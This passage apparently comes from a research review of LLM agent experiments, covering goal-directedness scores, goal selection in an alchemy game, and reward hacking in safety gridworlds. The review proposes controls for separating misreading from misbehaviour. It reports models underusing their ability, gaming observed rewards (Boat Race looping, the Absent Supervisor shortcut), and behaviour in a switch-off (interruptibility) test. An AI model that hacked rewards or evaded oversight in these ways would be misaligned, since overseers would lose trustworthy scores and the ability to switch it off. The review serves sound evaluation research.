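R is the agent's average return, R₀ is the return from random actions, and R_c is the return the agent would get if it fully used its abilities. Because the score measures how fully an agent uses its abilities, a weak agent can score 1 and a strong one can score low.

In one task, the models had three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each measurement of a block's height was noisy. In a separate test, the models only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues calculated R_c by recording the errors in these estimates and simulating which blocks an agent with such errors would pick.

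Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any. Models did better when urged to "really go for it", but still performed well below their estimated ability.

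#### Would the separate tests catch a misreading?

The small separate test would catch a misreading that also occurs there. The environment reports heights and block positions in short sentences, in the same form throughout. If a model often misread heights, its estimates would be worse in the separate test too. This would lower R_c, so the misreading would not count against the model's goal-directedness.

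A misreading that appears only in the whole task would weaken the comparison with the small tasks. With five blocks, a model might attach the right height to the wrong block. Everitt and colleagues partly guarded against this by leading Gemini models through the small tasks one after another in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they attempted the whole task without this guidance, so the length of the text was not the main problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

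The number of measurements is also better evidence than the towers alone. Misreading a height could produce a poor tower, but it hardly explains why every model took fewer measurements.

The method could help compare formats if researchers measured how well the agent reads each one. In an invented example, random play earns 0.1 in a game. With a text grid, the agent's reading and planning allow a score of 0.80, and it earns 0.70. With a coordinate list, it reads much worse, so its abilities allow only 0.35, and it earns 0.30. The raw score more than halves, but goal-directedness barely changes, from 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 to 0.2/0.25 = 0.80. The lower score would therefore be little evidence that the agent wanted the goal less when it got the list.

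This method works only if the agent tries its best in the short tests. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones. An agent that read carelessly even in the short tests would get too low an R_c, and so would look more goal-directed than it was.

### Choosing goals as text and on a screen

In most experiments the researcher sets the goal, but Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose it in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. In their alchemy game, a player picks one of six potions, tries a sequence of two or four ingredients, and learns whether the recipe was right. After some practice, the player gets 144 free choices and then a surprise test on all the potions.

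One study compared 50 runs from each of five models with the choices of 175 people. The people had played on a screen, but the models received text so that poor vision could not be mistaken for an unusual choice of goals.

GPT-5 chose the same potion twice in a row 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people. It usually found one easy recipe and stayed with it. During free play, 87% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 40% for people, but it got only 22% right in the final test, where people got 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made choices closer to people's and got 99% right in the test.

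The researchers then let GPT-5.4 play on a website that matched the original human experiment. The model repeated its previous potion 84% of the time and got 18% right in the final test. It differed from people on every measure except its average preference for certain positions on the screen.

Finding narrow choices in both formats strengthens the claim that these models select goals differently from people. GPT-5 played in text, so it can't have misread an image. GPT-5.4 used the same screen as people did, so a difference in format can't explain its choices. If format is still the cause, it must have affected the two models in different ways that led to the same kind of narrow choice.

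The support is limited, because the model and its reasoning effort changed along with the format. The finding that a model differs from people is also easy to repeat, since almost any malfunction would produce it. GPT-5.4 kept choosing the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked, while GPT-5 mostly stayed with recipes that had succeeded. GPT-5.4 may have failed to see that the flask was empty, and Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that the screen introduces perception as a possible cause. Running GPT-5.4 on the text version would show whether it also repeats failed recipes there.

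Even within the text version, the layout could create an apparent preference. In all 50 of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often. The researchers used ten arrangements of the game, so the first potion was not always the same one. With only one arrangement, Claude would have seemed to prefer a particular potion.

Two other versions of the game changed its wording. One replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, and the other replaced the names of the game's main elements with invented words. GPT-5 repeated its previous choice 99% of the time in both, so the potion theme did not cause its narrow choices. Claude's success during free play rose from 7% to 45% with the acrobatic moves but only to 17% with the invented words, so a different description can evidently make the same task much easier for a model.

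### Safety gridworlds without a stated goal

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts nine small games that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017 to test the safety of trained agents. Five of the games have two scores. The observed reward is the score the game gives the agent, and the hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. An agent with a high observed reward and a low hidden reward may be reward hacking, which means exploiting a badly specified reward.

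The prompt contained a bare grid of characters, the list of moves, recent observations and actions, and the information that the agent was the letter A. It had no legend and no objective, and it didn't show the reward. Çağatan and Zhao left these out partly so that models would not recognize the games and imitate safe behavior. These are some of the mean scores over 100 episodes:

| Game | GPT-5-mini: observed | GPT-5-mini: hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: hidden |
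|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that models game their specifications without any training on these tasks. I doubt the scores support this, because an agent can hardly exploit a reward it neither sees nor knows about.

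In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A model that exploited the supervisor's absence would have avoided the tile when the supervisor was present, so taking the same route both times looks more like the models did not know what the symbols meant. Taking the shortcut also automatically produces a gap between the two scores when the supervisor is absent, because the observed reward then omits the penalty.

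In Boat Race, the agent gets reward for crossing arrow tiles, and the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini often ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, which Çağatan and Zhao describe as an exploit. But the model earned less observed reward than the Qwen model, which completed laps as intended. This makes stepping back and forth a poor way to collect reward, and it may only show that the agent didn't know what to do.

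The researchers tested this concern on another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. The researchers stress that it still scored well below the Thinking model, which received no such instruction. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two. The researchers did not repeat the test with GPT-5-mini or in the other games.

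Tomato Watering involves a different kind of false belief, because the observation itself can be false. When the agent steps on a certain tile, every tomato appears watered. An agent that then stops watering may have read its observation correctly.

#### Which failures were misreadings

The clearest misreading made an agent look safe. In Safe Interruptibility, the tile marked I can switch the agent off, and the hidden reward is high if the agent doesn't try to avoid this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the I for an item to collect and walked into it. When the episode stopped, it concluded that it must have picked the item up. An observer who saw only its score would have thought it was willing to be switched off.

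Another misreading occurred in a game where the agent has to walk around lava in a changed layout. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini miscounted its column and reasoned that it was below the gap beside the lava. It moved up into the lava and lost 51 points. It knew what the L tiles were, so it had mistaken its position, not the meaning of a symbol. In another episode, it counted correctly and reached the goal.

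A third case is harder to classify. Çağatan and Zhao also trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the games. In Island Navigation, most of these models headed for the water, which ends the episode in failure. The researchers found that the models mistook the water for the goal. Training also favored this behavior, because every step loses a point and drowning early loses fewer points than wandering. A model could therefore have learned to end the episode quickly, regardless of how it interpreted the water. The untrained models already averaged between −2 and −8 points, so their episodes must have ended within a few steps, most likely in the water. Training may therefore have reinforced an existing misreading.

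Trained runs are better evidence of reward hacking than untrained runs, because training on a reward shapes the agent's behavior even if the agent never sees that reward. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race by stepping back and forth, while their hidden reward stayed near zero. A misread map is unlikely to explain this, since training rewarded the behavior.

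### Checks for future experiments

#### State the goal and explain the symbols

An experimenter should first run the same game with a legend and an explicit objective. If the strange behavior disappears, ignorance of the symbols or the objective was enough to explain it. If it persists, that explanation becomes unlikely, though the agent may still misread where things are. The Boat Race test added an explicit objective but no legend.

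#### Ask the agent to restate the map

Before each move, a copy of the agent should state the positions that matter, such as those of the exit, the key and any walls between them. The agent itself should not do this, because writing out a map can change how it plays. If the copy locates the exit correctly and the agent then walks to the key, the agent has not simply failed to find the exit. But it may read more carefully when asked about positions than when it plays. Asking several copies the same question can show whether an error is consistent or a guess.

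#### Score moves on the stated or decoded map

The experimenter can then check whether each wrong move is optimal on the agent's own map, first with the exit as the goal and then with the key. Wrong moves that lead to the exit on that map suggest misreading rather than bad planning or pursuit of the key. This check needs a chance baseline, such as how often the same moves fit maps from other boards. The experimenter should also report how often moves that are wrong on the agent's map are right on the true board. If the agent states its map, it has to do so before choosing a move, because otherwise it may adjust the map to justify the move.

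#### Rename the symbols

An experimenter can give the key a new letter and call it a pebble. If the agent then ignores it, the name was probably what attracted the agent, and the experimenter can rule out a wish for the object itself. If the agent still walks to it, the name was not needed to attract it. Swapping the symbols for the key and the exit, and correcting the legend to match, also reveals whether the agent has confused the two entries. New symbols may be easier or harder to read, so the agent should restate the map again after each change. If the observation is a list, the experimenter should also change the order of its entries.

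#### Cross goals with formats

The most informative design gives the same agent two goals in two formats. The agent is told to reach the exit in some runs and the key in others, and each instruction is tested in both formats, a text grid and a coordinate list. If the agent confuses the two objects, it should go to the wrong one about equally often under both instructions, and much less often in the format it reads better. If it favors keys, it should go to the key when told to reach the exit far more often than it goes to the exit when told to reach the key, and this imbalance should remain in the easier format. This result would rule out a misreading specific to one format, but not a habit tied to the word "key", so renaming the key is still necessary.

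None of the four studies varied both the goal and the observation format for the same model. Such an experiment on the boards from Arghal and colleagues would need only a second renderer and one changed line in the instructions.
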